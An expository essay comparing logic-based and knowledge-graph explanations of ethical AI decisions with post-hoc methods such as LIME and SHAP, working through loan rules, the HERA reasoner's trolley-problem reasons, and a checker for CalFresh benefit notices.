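# Explaining ethically grounded AI decisions: logic and knowledge graphs compared with post-hoc methods

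## What it means to explain an automated ethical decision faithfully

Banks, welfare offices, universities and courts use software to make decisions about people or to advise those who make them. Some of these decisions are ethically grounded, meaning that they are meant to follow stated moral or legal principles, such as lending only to people who can repay or not discriminating by race or sex. People usually want to know why a decision went against them, and there is more than one kind of answer.

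A bank that refuses a loan could show the applicant the rule it applied. For example, the bank may lend only to people who have either a guarantor or both a steady income and no past default, and this applicant has a past default and no guarantor. The bank could instead send a chart with a number for how much each fact in the application influenced the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant's age of 55 contributing 40% towards a rejection. Or the bank could name the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal. In the example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the applicant earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan on £45,000.

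The rule comes from a reasoner, a program that derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules. An ontology defines the words used in the rules, such as "guarantor". It is a formal vocabulary of a domain's concepts and the relations and constraints among them, for instance that a guarantor is a person and that nobody can guarantee their own loan. The facts are often stored in a knowledge graph, as entities joined by named relations (this applicant, *has guarantor*, that person). *The GraphBRAIN Knowledge Graph Framework for XAI through Multistrategy Reasoning* (Ferilli, Bernasconi and Redavid) counts the ontology as one part of the knowledge graph and the instances as the other. Payslips, forms and credit records must first be turned into statements the reasoner can use. A neural network or a clerk with a form may do this encoding.

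A bank that scores applicants with a large learned model has no rule to show, so it produces a post-hoc explanation by running a second method on the model after the decision. One kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its influence. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both do this. LIME gets its numbers by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one around the case in question. Another kind of explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision, and it can be found for either a written rule or a neural network. Wachter and colleagues recommended this kind largely because a bank can give it without conveying the internal logic of its model.

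In discussions of fairness, a protected feature is an attribute, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend. A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data, such as an analysis of an applicant's social network, can bring race or gender back into a credit score unnoticed. A chart that lists "postcode" among the influences may be accurate and still leave the reader unaware that postcode was a proxy for a protected feature.

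### Faithful, plausible, justified

The bank's explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the refusal, and plausible if people find it convincing. Whether the refusal was right is a question of justification, which concerns the decision more than the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflate faithfulness with plausibility, and it is just as easy to confuse either with justification.

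Faithfulness, plausibility and justification can each be present without the other two. If a programming mistake makes a bank's software reject every applicant whose account number ends in 7, a printout of the faulty line of code is a perfectly faithful explanation. But hardly any applicant would believe it, and nothing justifies the rejection.

If a system made the same mistake but explained its decisions with a text generator trained on loan officers' old letters, a refused customer might read that their disposable income was insufficient. The customer would find this convincing and be misinformed about a refusal that was wrong anyway. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this kind of system and note that training a generator on human-written explanations doesn't guarantee that its own explanations are faithful. They suggest that in court such an explanation may be the worst kind, because a judge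 could mistake a convincing account of a recidivism score (a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend) for the model's real reasoning.

A decision can also be justified when its explanation is neither true nor convincing, though this case is easier to overlook. Suppose the bank follows its own principles and refuses an applicant whose debts far exceed anything she could repay, but the attribution method wrongly attributes the refusal to the hour at which she applied. Nobody is convinced by the explanation, but the refusal is still justified.

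Jacovi and Goldberg give a good thought experiment against using people to judge faithfulness. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and so do better at their task, even though random highlights have taught them nothing about how the model works.

Legal writers care more about the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation, which identifies the main factors behind a decision, as part of a justification, which also shows why the decision is right and just. Górski separates the two more sharply, using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it), and argues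 that a refused borrower needs the latter. Górski has a point, but a bank can always supply a justification for a decision it reached on other grounds. If the real ground was a proxy for race, a respectable legal argument will hide it, so anyone checking for discrimination first needs a faithful account of how the decision was made.

### A worked example

Go back to the bank's rule and write S for a steady income, N for no past default and G for a guarantor:

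approve if (S and N) or G.

An applicant has all three, and the bank approves. A sufficient reason for the approval is a minimal set of facts about the applicant that guarantees it whatever the other facts are. Formally, let *f*(*x*) be the decision on an applicant *x*, and let *v* be the applicant in question. A set *A* of features is a sufficient reason if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every *x* that agrees with *v* on *A*, and if no proper subset of *A* has that property. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) adopted the name "sufficient reason" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*; some authors call this an abductive explanation or a prime implicant explanation.

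To find the sufficient reasons, hold some of the facts fixed and let the rest turn out as badly as possible for the applicant.

| Facts held fixed | Worst case for the rest | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | no income, a default, no guarantor | refuse |
| S | a default, no guarantor | refuse |
| N | no income, no guarantor | refuse |
| G | no income, a default | approve |
| S and N | no guarantor | approve |

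The guarantor alone is enough to guarantee approval, and so are the income and the clean record together, so the two sufficient reasons are {G} and {S, N}. The set {S, G} also guarantees approval, but it is not minimal because S is unnecessary. A chart of influences would give each of the three facts a bar, but the bars alone would not show that the guarantor is sufficient by itself while the income and the clean record are sufficient only together.

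A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change could alter the decision: a set *B* such that some *x* that differs from *v* only within *B* has *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*v*), with no proper subset of *B* sufficing. If the guarantor withdraws, the bank still approves the loan because of the applicant's income and clean record. If the applicant loses the job, the bank still approves because of the guarantor. The bank would refuse only if the applicant lost the guarantor and either the income or the clean record, so the contrastive explanations are {S, G} and {N, G}.

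Each of these sets contains at least one fact from every sufficient reason. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the general result that contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every sufficient reason, and that sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every contrastive explanation. A complete list of either kind is therefore enough to work out the other without going back to the model.

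The refused applicant from the opening has a steady income, a default and no guarantor. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) work through the same function with abstract variables in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, and their result applies here. The only sufficient reason for the refusal is the default together with the missing guarantor, and the income plays no part. There are two contrastive explanations: a clean record would have led to approval, and so would a guarantor. Only the second is much use as advice, because the applicant cannot undo the default.

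Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason. By that standard, the bank may say that it refused an applicant because of the default and the missing guarantor. But it may not tell the applicant who met every condition that it approved the application because of the guarantor. This seems right, since the bank would have approved that application without one.

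For a numerical feature such as income, a contrastive explanation establishes only that some other value would change the decision, and a rise to £31,000 may have no effect. The counterfactual of Wachter and colleagues gives a specific figure, £45,000, but it holds only for an applicant who is otherwise unchanged. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore define a stricter counterfactual, which guarantees the new decision across a whole region of cases and specifies which facts have to stay the same.

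### From MYCIN to hybrid systems

Explanation by rule is the older approach. The standard example is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to identify infections and recommend antibiotics. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group then realised that physicians could use an English version. Later, doctors could type WHY to move from a question up to the goal behind it, and HOW to move down to the evidence.

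In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in which a program asks a doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays a rule: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor asks how the program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, and it displays another rule. When the doctor asks how it established that the gram stain was negative, it answers "You said so." The trace is faithful to the program's reasoning, but it ends at what the doctor entered, so it would not reveal that the doctor had misread the stain.

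The trace also left out the reasons for the rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes discovering this when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The program did not contain that reason, so even a faithful trace could only repeat the rule to a student who asked about it. Clancey also records a reverse case. Students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but it still helps people remember a useful rule.

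Programs of this sort handled noisy data badly. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano recount in *Symbols and Neurons* that the field turned to neural networks and other learned models in the 1990s and 2000s, and largely set explanation aside. Interest in explanation returned in the mid-2010s, helped by the EU's data protection regulation and a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The post-hoc methods LIME and SHAP appeared in 2016 and 2017.

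Since 2020, researchers have moved back towards symbolic methods, mostly in hybrids that join a learned component to a symbolic one. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning from 2017 to mid-2025. About 45% described hybrids, 29% extracted rules or similar structures from a trained network, and 26% built symbolic knowledge into training.

### Faithful to which part, and by what test

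Ferilli and colleagues hold that symbolic AI is explainable by design because its explanation reports the steps the system actually took, whereas a post-hoc method constructs steps that might have led to the output and may be wrong. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, likewise call early expert systems inherently explainable. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, treat inherent interpretability as a claim that must be verified. They point to attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight its inputs, which researchers first regarded as self-explanatory and then began to doubt.

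Hybrid systems show why the doubt is reasonable for reasoners as well. In one common design, a neural network turns raw input into symbols and a reasoner draws the conclusion from them. In a loan system built this way, the network might read bank statements and output "steady income: no", and the reasoner would then refuse the loan. The derivation is faithful to the reasoner, but it doesn't show why the network classed the income as unsteady. If the network did so because of a pattern of part-time pay that is more common among women, the discrimination happened before any rule applied.

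Wachter and colleagues observed something similar about early expert systems, whose designers assumed that people had already settled questions such as when inflation counts as high. A counterfactual computed on the whole path, from bank statements to refusal, would include the part that the derivation misses. So a post-hoc method can cover more of a system than a trace does, even if it describes the reasoner less exactly.

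The choice of test also matters, as the small loan rule shows. Suppose two programs apply the rule. One checks for a guarantor first and stops if it finds one, while the other checks income and defaults first and stops if both are in order. Both programs make the same decision for every applicant. For the applicant who meets all three conditions, however, the first program's trace includes only the guarantor, and the second's includes only the income and the clean record. The sufficient reasons are identical for both programs because they depend only on which applicants get approved.

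Whether the traces or the sufficient reasons count as faithful depends on the test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. By that test, the traces fail and the sufficient reasons pass. Anyone who wants a record of the steps actually taken, as Ferilli and colleagues do, will reach the opposite verdict, because {S, N} includes facts that the guarantor-first program never read.

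Other tests delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes, or count how often a surrogate agrees with the model it imitates. These tests can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem for language models, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with an assessment of how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

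For loans, benefits, admissions and criminal risk scores, the comparison between reasoners and post-hoc methods then depends on which steps from documents to decision an explanation covers, and what test shows that it describes those steps correctly. This is a narrower comparison than the phrase "explainable by design" suggests.

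## How a logical reasoner derives the reasons for a moral verdict

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that takes a description of a situation and an ethical principle and determines whether an action is permissible. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel present it in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, together with IMMANUEL, a robot that discusses moral dilemmas with people. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney added a component that gives reasons for each verdict. Their main example is small enough to check by hand and shows what a reasoner's explanation contains and leaves out.

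### The model and the principles

A programmer gives HERA the situation as a six-part causal agency model. Lindner and Möllney illustrate it with a symmetric trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill person 1, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a second track, where it will kill person 2 instead.

| Part of the model | In the trolley problem |
|---|---|
| Actions | pull, refrain |
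| Consequences | D1 (person 1 dies), D2 (person 2 dies) |
| Structural equations | D1 := not pull; D2 := pull |
| Intentions | when pulling: to pull, and that person 1 lives; when refraining: to refrain |
| Utilities | 0 for each action, −1 for each death, +1 for each survival |
| Options | pull only; refrain only |

A structural equation specifies what makes a consequence true. For example, person 2 dies exactly when the bystander pulls. Refraining has its own variable, but no equation includes it, so refraining cannot cause anything in this model. Lindner and Möllney designed the model this way to represent the difference between causing a death and letting one happen.

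A consequence is bad if its utility is below zero. HERA uses the but-for test for causation. Under this test, an action causes a consequence if both occur and the consequence would not have occurred had the action's variable been set to false and the rest of the choice stayed the same.

An ethical principle is then a formula, and an action is permissible if the formula is true of it. The do-no-harm principle is

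for every consequence *c*: if Bad(*c*), then not Causes(action, *c*),

where *c* ranges over survivals as well as deaths. The deontological principle ignores consequences and looks only at the value of the act itself:

not Bad(action).

### The trolley problem worked through

If the bystander pulls the lever, person 2 dies (D2). Without the pull, D2 would have been false, so pulling caused the death. The death has a utility of −1, which makes it bad, so the do-no-harm principle forbids pulling.

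If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies. Under the equation for D1, person 1 still dies when both "refrain" and "pull" are off. Refraining therefore did not cause the death, so the do-no-harm principle permits refraining. The deontological principle permits both options because both acts have a utility of 0.

HERA could explain the permission to refrain by printing the whole formula. That would be accurate, but it contains eight conditions, a "bad" and a "causes" for each of the two deaths and two survivals. Lindner and Möllney look instead for sufficient reasons in the sense of the loan example, the smallest sets of conditions that guarantee the verdict. Half of the formula drops out at once. When the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives, and no action can cause something that does not happen. This leaves two requirements:

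1. person 1's death is not bad, or refraining does not cause it;
2. person 2's survival is not bad, or refraining does not cause it.

Taking one half from each requirement gives four sufficient reasons, and the model determines which of them hold.

| Sufficient reason for permitting refraining | Holds in the model? |
|---|---|
| Refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival | yes |
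| Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad | yes |
| Person 1's death is not bad, and refraining does not cause person 2's survival | no |
| Neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival is bad | no |

HERA expresses the first two reasons as sentences. The first is that refraining is permissible because it causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival. The second is that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death and because person 2's survival is not bad.

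The two numbered requirements are the necessary reasons, since refraining would be forbidden if either failed. Person 1's death is bad in this model whatever the bystander does, so Lindner and Möllney drop that half of the first requirement. HERA then outputs that refraining is permitted only if it did not cause person 1's death and person 2's survival was not both bad and caused. These are the contrastive explanations from the previous section. Making refraining a cause of person 1's death would be enough to reverse the verdict, and the only other way to reverse it takes two changes.

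Neither list answers "why?" very naturally, so Lindner and Möllney define a third kind of reason, a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one. They adapt it from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. Only one condition qualifies here, which gives the short answer that "refraining does not cause the death of person 1". Under the deontological principle, the short answer is that refraining is not morally bad.

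For a forbidden action, HERA negates the formula and proceeds in the same way. The only sufficient reason that pulling the lever is forbidden is that person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. Each of these two conditions is also necessary, so HERA can output the short explanation, "Pulling the lever is impermissible, because the death of person 2 is bad."

The method does not always give a short answer. Suppose that pulling the lever would kill both people. Either death is enough to forbid it, so removing one would not change the verdict, and no necessary reason is part of a sufficient one. The same was true of the loan applicant with both a guarantor and a good record. The method is also slow. Lindner and Möllney report that explaining the permission to refrain takes several minutes on a desktop computer under the more complex principle of double effect, because the program lists every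 sufficient reason and there may be exponentially many.

### Rules, learned principles and arguments

HERA is one of several designs. Many researchers use answer set programming, in which a program consists of rules such as "an answer is unethical if it is incorrect". A rule can also depend on the absence of information, applying unless there is evidence of an exception. A solver then finds every consistent set of conclusions, called an answer set. There may be several or none. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that answer set programming suits ethics because ethical rules allow exceptions.

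*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) lists the principles that researchers have formalised with these and similar methods, including act and rule utilitarianism, codes of conduct, the doctrine of double effect and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. More recent work includes a logic for Kant's formula of universal law in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026).

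An answer set program can explain a decision by listing the rules whose conditions held, and it can also show where principles conflict. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, consider a care robot whose seriously ill patient refuses medication. Under one rule, the robot should give the medicine if the risk is high and it is acting for the patient's benefit. Under another, it should not give the medicine if the patient refuses and it is respecting autonomy. The solver returns two solutions, one for each principle, so the explanation shows which principle each course of action keeps and which it gives up. If the patient does not refuse, the solver returns a single solution that satisfies both principles.

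Other systems learn their principles from cases. Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Its best-known use in ethics is the medical adviser in *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). The designers scored how far each possible action satisfied or violated duties such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm. Ethicists had decided the training cases, and the program learned from them when one action takes precedence over another. It tackled a dilemma with 18 possible cases, and four training examples were enough to learn a principle that covered the rest. A later system, EthEl, applied the method to reminding elderly patients to take their medication. In Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, a more general tool, the explanation consists of the clauses of the learned principle that selected the action,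 and similar decided cases can serve as further support.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, show step by step how a program learns ethical rules for a customer service chatbot. A trainer first labels as unethical an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. From this one case, the program infers that every answer is unethical. A second case, an acceptable answer backed by evidence, narrows the rule to answers without evidence. In the third case, the chatbot tells a customer that she will get fat without the product. This plays on her emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical. The fourth answer plays on emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The program now has two rules, that an answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence and that it is unethical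 if it spreads a false belief. Anyone reading these rules can see that neither mentions emotional manipulation, which the designers had also meant to discourage.

A third family weighs arguments. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot that must choose between answering a patient's call and recharging its battery. It does not know whether the patient needs water or resuscitation, only how likely each is. The robot builds a graph in three layers:

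- The first layer has an argument for each possible case and each principle that applies to it, with a strength equal to the probability of the case times the importance of the principle.
- The second layer adds up the strengths in favour of each option.
- The third adds each option's ordinary usefulness to its moral strength and picks the highest total.

An option with a moral strength of 18 and a usefulness of 3 would therefore beat one that scores 10 on both. The robot stores the graph as a record of why it acted. Baum et al. call explanation a by-product of deciding this way, but they leave open how to extract a useful explanation from the graph.

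The weighing can let a less important principle override a more important one. Suppose the principle about resuscitation has an importance of 100, and the principle about recharging before trivial errands has an importance of 10. If there is a 5% chance that the patient needs resuscitation, the argument for answering has a strength of 5 and the argument for recharging has a strength of 9.5. If usefulness is ignored, the robot would recharge. Baum and colleagues accept that their design cannot guarantee an attempt to save a life, and they want stricter rules for dangerous applications.

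### Why the reasons should be faithful

The strongest argument that such reasons are faithful is clearest in HERA, where the verdict is the truth value of a formula in a model. Every sufficient reason that HERA reports is true in that model and logically implies the formula. If the solver works correctly, HERA cannot report a reason that belongs to another principle, or a condition that had no bearing on the verdict. Surrogate models do not guarantee this, which is why Dyoub and colleagues recommend models that are interpretable from the start.

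The argument is sound, but it depends less on HERA being a reasoner than it may seem. HERA first checks the formula, and then a separate routine searches for the reasons, so the explanation is post-hoc in the ordinary sense. It is still faithful because the routine works on the exact formula instead of an approximation. Lindner and Möllney note that their system can be regarded as a classifier that sorts situations into permissible and impermissible, and they point to earlier work that computed the same kind of reasons for Bayesian classifiers. An exact method applied to a learned model would therefore have the same guarantee of faithfulness. The advantage of the logical system is that its reasons use terms such as "bad" and "causes", whereas a learned model's reasons might refer only to pixel values or account codes.

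The guarantee covers only the part that the logic controls, as in the loan system that read bank statements with a neural network. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns from rewards to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. A logical module called a shield removes actions that conflict with the agent's moral reasons. One rule makes the agent wait if someone is on the bridge, and another makes it rescue anyone who is drowning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops this design further.

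Suppose that someone is drowning, someone else is blocking the bridge, and the agent has no priority between the two rules, so it picks one at random. If it picks the rule about waiting, the shield removes the move onto the bridge, and the learned policy chooses among the five remaining actions. "It waited because there was a person on the bridge" is a correct report of the rule that applied. But a faithful explanation of the whole decision would also have to include the random draw between the rules and the learned policy's choice to stand still rather than, say, step to the left.

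The argumentation graphs lose the guarantee too if a program reconstructs them after a learned black box has decided, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much depends on the model

The more serious objection is that the verdict depends on what the programmer puts into the formula and the model. Lindner and Möllney's deontological principle permits pulling the lever, although many textbooks hold that deontology forbids it. They point out that a modeller could get the textbook answer by giving the act of pulling a negative utility, which would make sense to someone who thinks that pulling the lever and killing person 2 are the same act. This would change the verdict without changing the principle. HERA's explanation would then be that pulling is impermissible because it is morally bad. That explanation would be faithful, but the bystander would not learn from it why the modeller chose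 a negative number.

How the modeller represents refraining matters just as much. If the modeller had represented it simply as not pulling, refraining would count as causing person 1's death, because that person would have lived had the bystander pulled. The do-no-harm principle would then forbid both options.

A bank that used the do-no-harm principle would face the same choice. If its programmers modelled a refusal as refraining, the principle would permit every refusal, however badly it affected the applicant, and the explanation would accurately state that refusing causes no harm. If they modelled a refusal as an act with consequences, they would have to decide whether going without a loan is bad, and how it compares with a debt the applicant can't repay. An applicant could read a correct derivation without learning that this modelling choice had determined the verdict.

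The definition of causation can also decide a verdict. In a dilemma from Lindner and colleagues, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest passenger into the sea. The principle of double effect does not allow a bad consequence to be the means to a good one, so one would expect it to forbid this. HERA permits it because the man would have drowned anyway, so by the but-for test, throwing him overboard does not cause his death. The do-no-harm principle would permit it in the same model for the same reason. Few people would accept "throwing him into the sea did not cause his death" as an explanation, but it follows from the formula.

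Sarmiento and colleagues consider the but-for test inadequate for ethics. In their example, two factories discharge waste into a lake at the same time, and either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. Under the but-for test, neither factory caused the harm. The paper replaces it with a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Both factories are then causes. If one factory had started hours earlier and already ruined the water, only that factory would be a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their answer set program computes their version of this test correctly and completely. The new test is an improvement, but two reasoners with the same do-no-harm principle can reach opposite verdicts about the same factory, each with a faithful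 explanation, if they use different causal tests.

They find a similar problem in earlier trolley programs, some of which made the death a direct effect of pulling the lever, so that pulling it became something like shooting the person. They recommend encoding only that the lever moves the trolley and letting the program work out the rest. But even a good causal theory cannot supply facts that the modeller left out. In their example, a decision about compulsory vaccination looks different if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and different again if most of those people belong to one sex or ethnic group. Without those facts, a reasoner would derive its verdict with no sign that discrimination was at issue.

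Words like "harm" and "honesty" also need interpretation before a program can use them. Dyoub and colleagues observe that codes of conduct contain terms whose meaning changes with the context, and that experts can hardly write detailed rules for every situation in advance. HERA defines "harm" as any consequence with a negative utility that passes the but-for test, and this definition is also a philosophical position. Some moral reasons may not fit the format. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. "I visit you because visiting is not bad" would be a poor reason to give the friend, who would hope the visit was motivated by affection.

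These objections concern justification more than faithfulness, because HERA's reasons still match its formula when the formula is questionable. But they also concern faithfulness if "what produced the decision" includes the modeller's choices, as it should whenever another reasonable choice would have reversed the verdict. Reasoners have an advantage here because their utilities and equations are written down, so an explanation could include them and a critic could change one and run the program again. In a learned model, the corresponding choices are spread across the training data and the objective, where they are much harder to find. However, this advantage is only potential as long as the system outputs nothing more than "the death of person 2 is bad".

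### Several principles, and rules that change

Lindner and colleagues respond to moral disagreement by running several principles on the same model. They give three reasons. More people are likely to accept an action that several principles permit, a robot can hesitate and ask a person when the principles disagree, and designers can give different robots different moral outlooks. They compare three principles:

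- The utilitarian principle permits only the option with the greatest total utility.
- The Pareto principle permits any option unless another is better in some respect and worse in none.
- Double effect requires that the act itself is not bad, that the agent intends some good and nothing bad, that nothing bad serves as a means to the good, and that the good outweighs the bad.

They apply these to the usual trolley problem, with five people on one track and one on the other, to the boat example, and to a care robot that gets an elderly man to exercise by falsely telling him it will be sent to the junkyard if he doesn't.

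| Principle | Trolley | Boat | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | only acting permitted | only acting permitted | only acting permitted |
| Pareto | acting and refraining both permitted | only acting permitted | acting and refraining both permitted |
| Double effect | acting permitted | acting permitted | acting forbidden |

A robot could usefully report the disagreement about the lie, along with the reason under each principle. Agreement is harder to interpret, because all the principles are applied to the same model. All three permit throwing the man off the boat, but double effect permits it only because of the but-for test, so its agreement adds little support for the verdict.

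How a programmer models a case can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. Lindner and colleagues encode the wrongness of the lie in two ways, assigning −1 either to the act itself or to its consequence, the man's false belief. Double effect forbids the lie under both encodings. With the first, the reason is that lying is bad in itself, and with the second, it is that the robot uses something bad as a means.

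They partly address uncertainty about values by having the robot keep several models, each with a probability. In their deliberately silly example, the robot does not know whether people value cakes or deaths, so it starts with four equally likely models. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, and after each observation it raises the probability of the models that fit. Under the utilitarian principle, it ends with a probability of 0.8 that baking a cake is permissible and 0.2 that killing is. Under the Pareto principle, the figures are 0.96 and 0.36. The robot could report these numbers as an honest measure of its doubt, but the method doesn't yet cover doubts about causes and intentions, which made the difference in the boat case.

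Baldi and colleagues leave the final choice to a person and use weights only as guidance. In the case of the patient who refuses medication, they rate the risk of harm, which supports giving the medicine, at 7 and the strength of the refusal at 9, so the program slightly favours respecting the refusal. They attach weights only to the facts and avoid ranking autonomy and benefit in advance, but someone still has to rate the strength of a refusal and the risk of physical harm on the same scale. If the refusal were rated 6, the program would recommend giving the medicine.

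The remaining reply is to let cases correct the rules. In the bridge example, a person who sees the agent wait while someone drowns can tell it that it should have rescued them, and why. The agent adds the rescue rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rule it followed. One correction is enough to settle the conflict between waiting and rescuing. The agent can then cite this priority in its next explanation, whereas its last explanation hid the fact that it had chosen at random. Baum and colleagues have not yet evaluated the method, and they leave open what happens when the people giving feedback contradict one another.

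Learning from cases also shifts the dispute to which cases to use and which features should describe them. The chatbot's program could learn only about evidence, false beliefs and emotions because its designers gave it no other features. Anderson and Anderson rely on ethicists agreeing about many particular dilemmas even when they disagree about theory. Such agreement is plausible for reminding a patient to take medicine, but much less so for loans or criminal risk scores, where people disagree about the particular decisions too. Dyoub and colleagues want ethicists to approve any rule that a program generates. This is easier with a learned rule than with a neural network, because the ethicists can read the rule before anyone uses it.

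## What ontologies and knowledge graphs contribute to an explanation

HERA's programmers write a small model by hand for every dilemma. A bank or a welfare office applies many rules to thousands of people, so it needs one vocabulary for all its rules and one place to keep all its facts. An ontology provides the vocabulary, and a knowledge graph stores the facts. Whether they make an explanation more faithful depends on what the system uses them for.

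### Deciding, checking and wording

Suppose the bank's ontology includes the axiom that nobody can guarantee their own loan. An applicant with a past default names herself as guarantor under her maiden name, and the knowledge graph links both names to one person. If a reasoner makes the loan decisions, it concludes from the axiom that she has no guarantor and refuses the loan. Because the axiom is a step in the decision, a trace of the decision will include it.

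The bank might instead let a learned model decide, and use the ontology to check the refusal letter. If the letter gives the missing guarantor as the reason, a reasoner can confirm that this agrees with the facts and the bank's rules, but not that the model refused the applicant for that reason.

Or the ontology might only supply readable names for the data. For example, an attribution method finds that column 14 had the most influence, and the ontology translates "column 14" into "guarantor".

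| Role of the ontology | What the explanation can be faithful to |
|---|---|
| Deciding: its axioms are premises of the decision | The inference, from the encoded facts onwards |
| Checking: a reasoner compares a decision or letter with the rules | The result of the check, but not the process behind the decision |
| Wording: it translates features into familiar concepts | Whatever the post-hoc method underneath is faithful to |

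Changing an ontology can show which role it plays. If the bank deletes the axiom about guarantors, a reasoner that decides will approve the loan. A learned model will still refuse it, and only the verdict on the letter will change. If the ontology only supplies words, deleting the axiom has no effect. A check that can block a decision falls in between, because it helps to decide the cases it blocks.

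Ontologies can still make explanations easier to understand. Stan and colleagues point to work by Confalonieri, Weyde and others in which mapping low-level features to domain concepts did this for surrogate explanations. They add that symbolic form alone doesn't make an explanation comprehensible, since its length, layout and choice of terms also matter. But if the attribution method wrongly picks column 14, and the ontology maps that column to guarantors, the explanation will be convincing but wrong. The mapping could also hide a proxy, for instance by classifying "postcode" as "local economic conditions".

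### Checking food-benefit notices against the law

Checking is useful in public administration. In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) complain that governance standards for AI mostly verify processes and seldom test whether individual decisions are correct. Sunny's master's thesis, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), describes a program that runs a similar test for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance programme. A county that ends someone's CalFresh benefits must send a notice stating the legal basis, and this notice is often the only public account of the decision. The program checks whether the reason in the notice is compatible with the law.

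It works in three steps:

1. The program splits the state's manual of eligibility rules into clauses and builds an ontology from their terms. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then translates each clause into a logical formula, which the program stores with its legal citation.
2. The same language model translates the county's reason into a formula that uses the same terms. The program adds the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
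3. A solver looks for a way to make all the formulas true together. If there is none, it returns a small set of formulas that conflict, along with their citations.

A 2026 conference version of the work follows one case from San Diego County. The county had ended the benefits of a person living alone because their gross income was above the limit for a household of one. The relevant rule became

if GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize), then not Eligible.

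The claimant had earned $728.11 and received $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, for a total of $2,678.41. The limit was $2,082. The solver found no conflict between these facts, the rule and the termination. When the researchers changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver reported a conflict and cited the provision on gross income, because an income above the limit can't justify an approval.

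A conflict in this system means that the justification fails, but the conference version stresses that the decision itself may still be right. Sunny acknowledges that a notice framed in legally acceptable terms would pass even if something else had produced the decision. For example, the notice would pass if a county's software had singled out the claimant because of a foreign surname and a clerk had then found the excess income. The program therefore checks justifications, which is useful to an appeals lawyer, but it provides no evidence of faithfulness.

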